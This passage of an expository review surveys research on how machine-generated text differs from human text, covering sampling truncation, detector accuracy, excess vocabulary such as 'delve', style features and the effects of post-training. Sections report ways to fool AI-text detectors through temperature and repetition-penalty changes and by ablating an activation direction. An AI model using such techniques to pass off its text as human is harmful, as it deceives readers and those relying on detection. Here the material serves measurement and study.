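| Nucleus, p = 0.99 | 0.8% |

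People chose the model's top-ranked token about half the time, and most of their other choices also ranked high. The rule excludes their occasional low-ranked choices, which are mostly in content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and similar words). In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models at k = 10, it excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, but only 12% of those in words like "the" and "of".

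The models had probably seen some of the books and Wikipedia articles in training, which would make the human choices look more predictable and the exclusion rates too low. One news passage about events in January 2026, after the models were trained, had exclusion rates of 25% under GPT2-XL and 15% under Qwen2-7B at k = 10, compared with an average of 16% for news. Exclusion therefore also occurs in new text, but one passage isn't enough to tell how much memorisation lowers the averages.

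In these tests, the exclusion rate was close to the share of probability that the rule removed. At k = 50, for example, the allowed tokens held 92% of the model's probability, and people chose from outside them 8% of the time. The models were therefore about right on how often people pick from the tail, so a high exclusion rate doesn't mean that a model predicts people badly. As Garcés Arias and colleagues point out, the models may still have been wrong about which tail words people pick.

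### From single tokens to whole passages

Suppose a rule excludes 8% of human tokens, and exclusions are independent of one another. The program could have produced a 500-token human passage only if the rule allowed every token in it, which has probability

0.92⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁹,

or less than one in a quintillion. Almost every human passage would contain a forbidden token, and no machine passage ever would, so the distance between the two is almost exactly 1. Even nucleus sampling at p = 0.99, which excludes only 0.8% of human tokens, would leave just 0.992⁵⁰⁰, or 1.8%, of human passages reachable. The distance would then be at least 0.98. None of this requires any error in the model's probabilities.

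The KL divergence from people to the program is infinite in both cases, because the program gives zero probability to some texts that people write.

Exclusions are not independent, and Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that rates for tokens don't determine how many whole passages are reachable. In the most extreme case, 8% of human passages would consist entirely of forbidden tokens and the rest would contain none, so the forbidden tokens would guarantee a distance of only 0.08. Moderate clustering lowers this minimum much less. At an 8% rate, a 500-token passage contains 40 forbidden tokens on average. If these came in independent clumps of ten, there would be about four clumps per passage, and only about 2% of passages (e⁻⁴) would have none. For the distance to be far below 1, a large share of human passages would have to contain no forbidden tokens.

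Checking a text directly for tokens that truncation would have excluded requires the model, the prompt and the decoding rule. Outsiders rarely have all three, so practical detectors have to rely on the traces that truncation leaves in the text.

### Detection from two measurements

To see how strong those traces are, Garcés Arias and colleagues generated 1,862,394 texts with six open models and 59 decoding settings. They measured each text's average log-likelihood under a separate model, OPT-2.7B, and its lexical diversity, which falls when two-, three- and four-word sequences repeat. For each combination of model, setting and type of writing, they trained simple classifiers on these two numbers alone. The average AUROC was about 0.97, which implies a distance of at least 0.75.

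The traces are much the same from one model to another. A classifier trained only on GPT2-XL's texts had an average AUROC of 0.949 on texts from five newer models, compared with 0.950 for classifiers trained on each model's own texts.

Looser truncation generally made detection harder. The average AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.935 as p rose from 0.6 to 0.95, and from 0.988 to 0.924 as k rose from 1 to 15. But it rose again to 0.955 at k = 50, where the rule excludes fewer human words, so excluding them can't fully explain the results. Some settings also made the models repeat themselves, which would affect the diversity measure. The generation software may also have applied default cutoffs, so we can't be sure that each setting tests only one rule.

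A probability floor, another kind of sampling rule, gives a better test of whether exclusion matters. It excludes any token whose probability is below some small value, however many tokens that leaves. Suppose fifty words would suit a sentence equally well and each has a probability of 2%. Top-k sampling with k = 10 excludes forty of them, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 excludes five, and a floor of 0.1% excludes none. The floor still excludes improbable words when one choice is obvious.

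The best floor tested had an exclusion rate of 4.2%, compared with 8.8% for nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 in the same analysis. Garcés Arias and colleagues then generated new texts with floor rules. For Qwen2-7B, the lower a rule's exclusion rate, the lower the AUROC, and the best floor reduced the AUROC by 0.14 with one type of classifier and 0.16 with another. For GPT2-XL, the same floor reduced the exclusion rate from 9.2% to 6.1%, but the AUROC rose by 0.01 with one classifier and fell by 0.11 with the other.

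A floor also wouldn't let the program produce most whole human passages. If exclusions are independent, a 4.2% exclusion rate means the program could produce only about one in two billion human passages of 500 tokens. The lower AUROC for Qwen2-7B therefore means that its text matched human text better on two measurements, but the distance between whole passages may have stayed close to 1.

### Small changes that defeat a detector

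Dubois and colleagues tested how a detector copes when only the sampling changes. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had Llama-3.2-3B write 37 counterparts to each, one for every sampling configuration. Their results for the likelihood-based detector Binoculars include these:

| Sampling configuration | Average perplexity | Binoculars AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.99 |
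| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.02 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 74 | 0.64 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.07 |

A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. At a temperature of 1.1, the model's text is far less predictable than the human texts, which had an average perplexity of 14.3. Binoculars looks for unusually predictable text, so it labels the model's text human. Raising the temperature has taken the model's text from more predictable than human writing to less predictable, and it ends up further from human writing than it started. At a temperature of 1.2, an abstract about image segmentation turned into strings of unrelated words and computer code.

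If the verdicts of Binoculars were swapped, its AUROC at a temperature of 1.1 would be 0.98, which implies a distance of at least 0.8. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold to Binoculars so that it also flags text with very high scores.

Trained classifiers can make the same mistake. One trained on text sampled at temperatures below 1 was 95% accurate on such text but only 63% accurate on text sampled at temperatures above 1. When the training data included every configuration, accuracy was at least 95% on all of them. The higher-temperature text was therefore distinguishable from human text, but the first classifier had learned only one of the ways machine text can differ. Even with the mixed training data, accuracy fell to an average of 72% when the human news articles in the test came from a different source.

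*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) found a similar pattern in a classifier that relied heavily on how typical a text was. Raising the temperature changed its label to "human" on 86 of 100 machine texts it had previously caught. At very high temperatures it labeled the text as machine-written again, because the writing was now odd in a different way.

### What remains without truncation

Truncation made GPT-2's text easier to detect in Ippolito and colleagues' experiment, but much of the difference from human text was there without it. The experiment is a fairly clean test because the human passages came from the same kind of web text as GPT-2's training data, and each machine passage began with the same token as a human one. For 192-token passages, the AUROC was 0.92 on text sampled from the model's untruncated probabilities, which implies a distance of at least 0.6. On top-k text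 it was 0.99, which implies a distance of at least 0.86.

The result was similar for a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. When trained on untruncated text from this model, Dubois and colleagues' classifier was 96% accurate on such text, which implies a distance of at least 0.92.

Part of the remaining difference comes from errors that build up as a model writes. During training, the model predicts each token from real text. When it generates, it continues from its own output, and one odd token makes another more likely. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that this makes GPT-2's word choices more random as a text goes on.

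In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether larger models avoid the problem. They compared the average surprisal of a model's own text, H(Q), with the average surprisal of human text under the same model, H(P) + KL(P‖Q). The likelihood gap in the previous section is the difference between these two quantities, which are equal for a perfect model. In base models of up to 72 billion parameters, the surprisal of the model's own text rose well above that of human text, and the excess grew with the length of the text. For stories and Wikipedia articles, large models were nearly as bad as small ones.

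They explain this with a simplified model in which a generator goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of producing such a token after m training examples is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1).

For computer code, α is about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data makes the chance ten times smaller. For stories, α is about 1.1, and the same increase only halves it. Human language has so many rare items that a larger training set keeps adding new ones. Measured improvement with model size was also slow for text and faster for code.

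### The sampler or the model

Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so it can't be divided into a share for the sampler and a share for the model. For GPT-2, a truncating rule could make the distance between whole machine-written and human passages almost 1, even if the model's probabilities were perfect. Without truncation, the model's errors still make the distance at least 0.6. Fixing only the sampler or only the model would therefore leave a detectable difference.

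The two causes are also connected, because developers truncate sampling to hide the model's errors. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature makes a base model's text less erratic but also lowers the probability the model gives to what people wrote. They prove that a procedure could in theory make the text less erratic without lowering that probability, but it is far too slow to use.

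For assistants, more of the narrowing happens inside the model. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of tokens a model chooses among at each step. In the Llama models they tested, post-training typically divided this number by two to five, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A truncating rule then removes little probability. It may still exclude many words that people would use, but the model would seldom produce them even without the rule.

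Researchers can separate the effect of the model from the effect of sampling by keeping the decoding rule fixed and changing the model. Anand and colleagues ran base models and their post-trained versions at the same temperature (1) and nucleus cutoff (0.95), so the sampling rule can't explain any difference between them. Outsiders can no longer do the opposite experiment, keeping the model fixed and changing the decoding rule, on some commercial models. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting users send.

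## Which words and constructions distinguish models from people?

The chatbots of 2023 to 2025 used "delve", "intricate" and "tapestry" far more often than people did, and they favoured noun-heavy sentences with trailing -ing clauses. Researchers can measure such habits in published writing without knowing who or what wrote any particular text. But the habits differ between models and change with updates, and human writers have begun to copy some of them and avoid others. If a well-known habit disappears, that is therefore only weak evidence that models have come closer to human writing.

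### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method for estimating deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic, which compares actual deaths with the number that earlier years would predict. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then predicted the 2024 share from 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it:

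expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × (2022 share − 2021 share).

If a word was becoming rarer, they kept its expected share at the 2022 level, which makes the excess smaller.

Suppose 4% of abstracts contained some word in 2021 and 4.5% did in 2022. Extending that rise for two years gives an expected share for 2024 of 4.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 5.5%. If the actual share is 9%, the gap is 3.5 percentage points and the ratio is 9/5.5, or about 1.6. Ratios are useful for finding rare words, such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, while gaps are useful for finding common words, such as "potential", which exceeded its expected share by 5.2 points.

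Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above one point. The pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, nearly all of them related to the pandemic itself, like "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454 excess words, and 379 of them were style words like "showcasing", which would suit a paper on any topic, so a new disease or discovery would not explain their sudden rise. Two thirds of the style words were verbs.

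### Why the gap is a lower bound

Let β be the share of abstracts that went through a language model, m the share of those that contain a given word, and h the share that would contain it if people had written everything. Then

gap = β × (m − h).

Since m − h is at most 1, β is at least as large as the gap, so at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts must have gone through a model to account for the excess of "potential". The true figure is higher if some of the processed abstracts lack the word or would have contained it anyway.

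Counting abstracts that contain any word from a list raises the lower bound. A list of 291 rarer style words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the bound. Because m can't exceed 1,

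β ≥ gap / (1 − h).

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in the collection contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. This 17-point gap means that β, the share of abstracts that models helped to write, is at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. If the list of words is long enough, nearly every processed text contains at least one of them, so m, the share that do, is close to 1 and the bound is close to β. By this method, models had helped to write 68% of abstracts and some part of 89% of full papers by December 2025.

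These newer figures depend on extending a straight-line trend from 2018–2022 by three years. In a simulation, the method's estimates were within two percentage points of the true share, but the simulated words occurred independently of one another, which real words don't. Surveys give these figures some support. In one by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, over 70% of respondents were using language models for writing assistance in mid-2025.

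The quantity m − h is also a lower bound on the total variation distance between processed and human abstracts. If the 68% figure is right, "these" must appear in about 58% of processed abstracts, compared with 33% of human ones, so the distance is at least 0.25 based on this word alone. The gap alone couldn't have shown this, because a small gap can mean either that few authors use models or that models barely overuse the word.

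### Estimating the share of machine text

A mixture estimate measures m by having a model write sample texts. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, the study of peer reviews mentioned earlier, works as follows:

1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT, and have a model review papers under the same instructions.
2. Record how often each adjective appears in human sentences and in machine sentences.
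3. Use these rates to calculate each new sentence's probability under the human distribution, P(x), and under the machine distribution, Q(x). This means multiplying the probabilities of the adjectives it contains and of the absence of all the others.
4. Treat the new reviews as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, and find the α that makes them most probable, by maximising the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all sentences.

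Suppose the single adjective "meticulous" appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of machine sentences and 3% of the new sentences (invented numbers). Then the estimated machine-written share of the new sentences is α = (3 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 20%. The real estimates for four AI conferences ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied the method to 1.1 million papers. They estimated that by September 2024 a model had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. On test mixtures with a known share of machine text, the error was always below 3.5 percentage points. The method also gave an estimate of 2–3% for November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, when the true figure should have been close to zero. Perhaps a third of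 the mathematics estimate is therefore error.

The method can give a wrong estimate if scientists use models differently from the researchers. If authors delete half of the uses of "meticulous" before submitting, its true rate in machine sentences is 5.5%, and the example should give α = 2/4.5, or about 44%, instead of 20%. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two mixture estimates for computer science abstracts from early 2024, 18% and 35%, and attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models. The excess-word method avoids this problem because it needs no machine-written samples, though it requires a guess about what people would have written without models.

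### Grammar and rhetoric

Word counts in published papers measure a blend of model text, human text and human editing. For a direct comparison, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage. They measured 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had compiled for describing varieties of English. GPT-4o differed most clearly on constructions like these:

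| Construction | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | She left, *slamming the door* | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | *That he lied* surprised nobody | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | *development*, *robustness* | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal co-ordination | *warm and friendly* | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | *The window was broken* | about half |

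The first four tend to pack more information into each sentence. They are common in formal prose, but the assistants used them even when continuing informal speech. The assistants' vocabulary was also insensitive to genre. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. These words would be unremarkable in a novel, but "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages across all genres. Because the word was so rare in the human passages, this difference alone implies a distance of at least 0.2.

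A classifier using only the 66 features was 66% accurate at identifying which of seven sources (people or one of the six models) wrote a passage, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes came from confusing the larger and smaller versions of the same model. It mistook 4.2% of machine passages for human and 9.8% of human passages for machine-written, which implies a distance of at least 0.86. Classifiers that distinguished people from one model at a time were typically 93–98% accurate, even on a second collection of texts. They did much worse on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5. On these abstracts, the classifiers trained on base models, whose grammar was closer to people's, did no better than chance.

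People's writing also varies from one passage to the next. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) allows for this by dividing each model's shift in style by the normal variation between two consecutive passages of human text.

More recent work finds that models also make writing less personal. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays people wrote with language models had half as many pronouns as essays they wrote themselves. Models asked for minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%, while people revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that first-person pronouns, contractions and words like "well" and "anyway" were typical of students' reports from before ChatGPT. Models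 also correct claims nobody has made, as in "Not a setback. A lesson." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) names this habit after a figure in classical rhetoric.

### Each model has its own habits

GPT-4o used words like "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, while the Llama models used them less. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart. It was 97.1% accurate on new texts, compared with 20% for guessing. If each model supplied a fifth of the texts, the total variation distance between two of the models is at least 0.94 on average.

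Most of the signal that told the models apart came from how often each one used particular words. The signal remained after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts, so Sun and colleagues suggest that part of it is in the content. A list of telltale words compiled from one model may therefore work poorly for identifying another model's text, even if both models' writing differs equally from people's.

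### Why models overuse "delve"

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies 21 words that spiked in PubMed abstracts without an obvious cause and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than scientists did. It also considers several explanations.

One possible explanation was that the words are common in the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what that data contains, so Juzek and Ward checked likely sources, including Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts. The words were far less common in all of these sources than in ChatGPT's writing. Some people had suggested that "delve" came from Nigerian English, through workers who helped to train the models. Juzek and Ward found no national variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. But their samples had only about a million words per variety, and "delve" appeared about 0.6 times per million words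 in PubMed abstracts from 2020. If "delve" were five times as common in one variety, that sample would contain only about three examples, so this check could easily have missed a real difference.

To test the role of architecture, they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same design. Human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones were about equally predictable to the base version, while ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version. This points to something in post-training, though the difference might have come from features of ChatGPT's text other than the 21 words.

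Models may well overuse certain words because of learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. In a first experiment, participants in India chose between abstracts with and without these words. The result was inconclusive, though participants disliked abstracts that began with "delve", perhaps because they already associated it with ChatGPT.

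In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) used a better design to test again whether people prefer the words that models overuse. They had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020. The post-trained version used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base version. It used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the human originals. The researchers then generated many abstracts from the same notes and picked pairs of similar length, one with many of these words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between them. After careless participants were excluded, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words. If the ratings were independent, a preference this large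 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The experiment supports one step of the explanation, that people like those who rate responses for AI companies slightly prefer these words. Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on the ratings, so they haven't shown that such a slight preference can produce a 29-fold increase. The two Llama versions also differ in other training, including training on examples of how to follow instructions, and Juzek and Ward leave open how much other causes contribute.

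### Why the signature moves

The em dash shows how quickly a model's habits can reverse. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, used it 3.28 times as often as people in standard essays, according to an independent researcher cited by McGill University, and instructions to stop had almost no effect. By August 2026, a study in *The Economist* had found that only Claude used more em dashes than human writers, and that ChatGPT used fewer than any other writer (Gruber, 2026). The models in the study also used fewer commas and semicolons than people, hardly any parentheses, and longer sentences. OpenAI had a strong reason to suppress ChatGPT's em dashes, because users mocked them, but an update could also have reduced them by accident.

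Text on the web changes more slowly. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked since the release* counts such habits in 490,000 English web pages. These are six-month averages per 10,000 words:

| | Em dashes | 27 AI-typical words and phrases | Negative parallelism ("not X but Y") |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| July 2025 | 8.6 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
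| January 2026 | 11.2 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

Em dashes were still spreading in January 2026, while the other two habits had declined slightly. The decline may not last, since vocabulary typical of AI also dipped in 2024 before rising again.

People's own language is changing too. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) found that a group of words ChatGPT favours had become unusually common in talks at a machine-learning conference as well as in abstracts, though some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had revised. Morteza Dehghani, a psychologist who oversaw a study of the subject, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even people who don't use language models are starting to write more like them. But Juzek told the Reuters Institute that causality is very hard to show, and almost all of the 21 words in his 2024 study were already becoming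 more common before ChatGPT. Other writers now avoid words that might make them look like a machine, and Holzwarth and colleagues don't know whether copying or avoidance has the larger effect.

### What a word list shows about distance

If a model stops overusing the words on a list, the lower bound that those words gave on its distance from human writers falls to zero. The distance may not have changed, because other words or constructions can still distinguish the model's text from people's. In the summer when ChatGPT's em dashes had become rare, the detector Pangram still caught every passage that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote from a basic prompt in Epoch AI's test.

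Suppressing a model's habit can also make it rarer than it is in human writing. Suppose 60% of human essays and 95% of a model's essays contain an em dash (invented numbers), which puts the two sets at least 0.35 apart. If an update cuts the model's share to 25%, they are still at least 0.35 apart, although a reader looking for em dashes would think the model's writing had become more human.

The choice of human reference text also matters. In a guide quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), Wikipedia editors say that models use more em dashes than nonprofessional writers in the same genre. A comparison with professionals might give a different result. In Holzwarth and colleagues' data, 92% of 2022 papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one word from a fixed list of markers, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the shares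 were 96% and 95%. On this measure, models seem to have brought many scientists' writing closer to that of colleagues in mainly English-speaking countries.

Recent human writing is also a risky reference because some of it is machine-written. If a share β of the supposedly human texts came from the model under test, the measured distance is (1 − β) times the true distance. At β = 0.68, the estimate for abstracts in December 2025, a true distance of 0.9 would shrink to about 0.29. This is the extreme case, since most of those authors probably used a model to edit their own text. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only human texts from before ChatGPT, but they will then count any change in people's vocabulary since 2022 as a difference between people and models.

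## Does post-training move a model's text away from human text?

Commercial detectors flag nearly everything that post-trained models write and very little of what their base models write, even when both continue the same human text. Post-training clearly changes a model's writing a great deal and usually makes its answers less varied. It is harder to show that this moves the writing further from human text, because detectors built to catch chatbots may miss the ways a base model's text differs from human text.

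### Three continuations of the same opening

Anand and colleagues took 500 human texts (student essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, opinion pieces and short stories from Reddit). They cut each one after its first 75 to 100 tokens and compared three continuations: the author's own, one by a base model, and one by the post-trained version of that model. They used eight pairs of open-weight models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and kept only machine continuations within 20% of the human continuation's length.

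Their first measurement needs no detector. They built an index of about 600 billion tokens of public text, nearly all from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the index, and then averaged the lengths. Suppose a text has five words, and the only runs it shares with the index are its first three words and its last two. The longest runs starting at each word are 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1 words long, so the average is 1.8. These are the real averages:

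| | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Short stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Student essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

The order is the same in every genre, though the gap between the two models is small for opinion pieces. The human scores are probably too high, because the index includes archives that some of the human texts came from. Post-trained models reuse less existing wording than base models do, but this could be partly because base models recite more passages memorised in training, which would raise their scores without making their own writing more human.

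The detectors gave a much larger gap. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones, and GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Pangram's flag rates imply a total variation distance of at least 0.89 between post-trained and base-model text. For base-model and human text, the same calculation would give a lower bound of only 0.09, even if Pangram never flagged a human text.

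These figures describe base models at their best. Anand and colleagues screened out base-model continuations that had broken down, for example into repetition, and no continuation was longer than 400 tokens, so errors had little room to build up.

The two models in a pair also got different prompts. The base model continued the text, while the post-trained one got an instruction such as "Write a news article about the following", with a summary and the opening words. To check whether this caused the gap, Anand and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same raw text as their base models. Detection rates were still 31, 51 and 90 percentage points higher than for the base models. The prompt format therefore explains some of the gap, and perhaps most of it for one model.

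Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found a similar gap with much shorter openings. They gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B the first sentence of each of 256 human passages and scored only what the models added. For the base version of Llama, GPTZero gave an average probability of 96.7% that a person had written the text, and Pangram gave 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen, and when the opening sentence was machine-written. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors mostly respond to the effects of post-training and to the surrounding text, rather than to any property that all machine text shares.

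### Removing one direction inside the model

Anand and colleagues also looked for the source of the recognisable style inside the models. As a language model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. They looked for one pattern in these numbers that separates a post-trained model from its base model:

1. Have both models continue 25 texts, and average each model's activations at one layer over all the tokens it writes.
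2. Subtract the base model's average from the post-trained model's, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v.
3. While the post-trained model writes, remove the part of each activation x that lies along v, leaving x − (x·v)v.
4. Try the directions from different layers, keep the one that lowers Pangram's detection rate most on the 25 texts, and test it on 500 new ones.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for the post-trained model and (1, 1) for the base model. The direction between these averages is (1, 0), and removing it turns an activation of (4, 2) into (0, 2). The first number, which post-training had changed, no longer has any effect.

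Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points in seven of the 11 post-trained models (the paper's text says eight, but its table of results shows seven). It barely changed in two others, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3. These are some of the results:

| Post-trained model | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 63% |
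| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 89% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 99% | 93% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 96% | 90% |

Damaging a model at random doesn't have this effect. Anand and colleagues removed five random directions, one at a time, from four of the models, and none lowered Pangram's rate by more than 1.6 points. Removing the chosen direction lowered it by 70 to 99 points on the same texts. So in most models, Pangram's classification depends heavily on a change from post-training that lies mostly along one direction.

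But the detectors don't all respond to the same thing. In Llama-3.1-8B, when the direction was chosen with Pangram, another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, still flagged 91% of the texts. Choosing the direction with Fast-DetectGPT cut that detector's rate to 22%, but Pangram still flagged 79%.

Removing the direction also made the writing worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the altered models' text about three quarters of a point below the normal post-trained text on a five-point scale, for both fluency and relevance, but still preferred it to the base models' text. Most of the changes were in style, such as plainer phrasing and fewer headings, but one altered essay contained the clumsy phrase "that's change", so some texts may have escaped detection because they had become clumsy. The text may also have moved away from the features the detector uses without moving closer to human writing.

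### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to get high scores from it. A penalty keeps the new model, π, close to the model it started from, π₀, so training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

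π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution π* and rearrange it as r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

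Suppose the starting model opens its replies in two ways equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favour of that opening by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The even split becomes about 88 to 12. This raises the average reward by 0.076, which is more than the 0.033 penalty for the change. With β = 0.05, the split would be 98 to 2.

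Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, warn that this kind of training can make a model strongly prefer what only a slight majority of raters prefer. Juzek and Ward, for example, measured a 52.4% preference for abstracts with more overused words. In a reward model fitted the usual way, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. Training with β = 0.1 would then turn an even choice between the two kinds of abstract into a 72 to 28 split.

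A text contains many such choices, and their effects add up. Suppose a text has 20 independent choices, each with a reward gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1. A detector that flags texts with at least 15 of the favoured options would catch 97.5% of the new model's texts and 2.1% of the old model's. The distance between the two models is therefore about 0.95 for the whole text, compared with 0.38 for a single choice.

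The new model's texts are also much more similar to one another. The chance that it picks the favoured option all 20 times rises from about one in a million to 8%. Measured by entropy, the variety of its texts falls from the equivalent of a million equally likely combinations to about 1,500.

Whether this change moves the model away from human text depends on how people write. If people split evenly on all 20 choices, as the old model did, then the new model is 0.95 away from human text. But if people choose the favoured option 88% of the time, training has made the model match them. The reward model learns what raters like to read, which can differ from what people write, and only the penalty for leaving π₀ in the formula favours human writing.

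That penalty is weaker protection than it seems, because π₀ is usually not the base model. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) describes a setup in which the penalty measures the distance from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, meaning training to reproduce example answers. The penalty therefore doesn't count changes made during that earlier stage. Some developers also leave the penalty out of later reinforcement learning.

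### Where the variety goes

Post-training usually consists of supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO) for preference training. DPO has the same objective as RLHF but trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety each stage removes. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The "Think" version reasons before it answers, the "Instruct" version answers directly, and "RL-Zero" models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes are in percentage points of the base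 model's variety:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety in both versions that had it, probably because of where the example answers came from. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other AI models. The Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned model, learned from a broader mix, and regained some of the lost variety. DPO may have done little to the Think version only because there was so little variety left to lose, so these figures don't give each method a fixed share of the loss.

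Training on machine-written examples also affects how closely a model's text resembles human text. A model that learns to reproduce another assistant's answers writes more like that assistant, whatever raters prefer.

Reinforcement learning reduced variety the least on average, but its effect depends on the task. On school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version, probably because the reward favoured the most common correct method. The RL-Zero results come from only a few kinds of reward, so a reward based on people's taste in prose might narrow a model's writing much more.

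Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Making the Think version answer without reasoning first didn't restore its variety, so the narrowing is in the trained model rather than the reasoning format.

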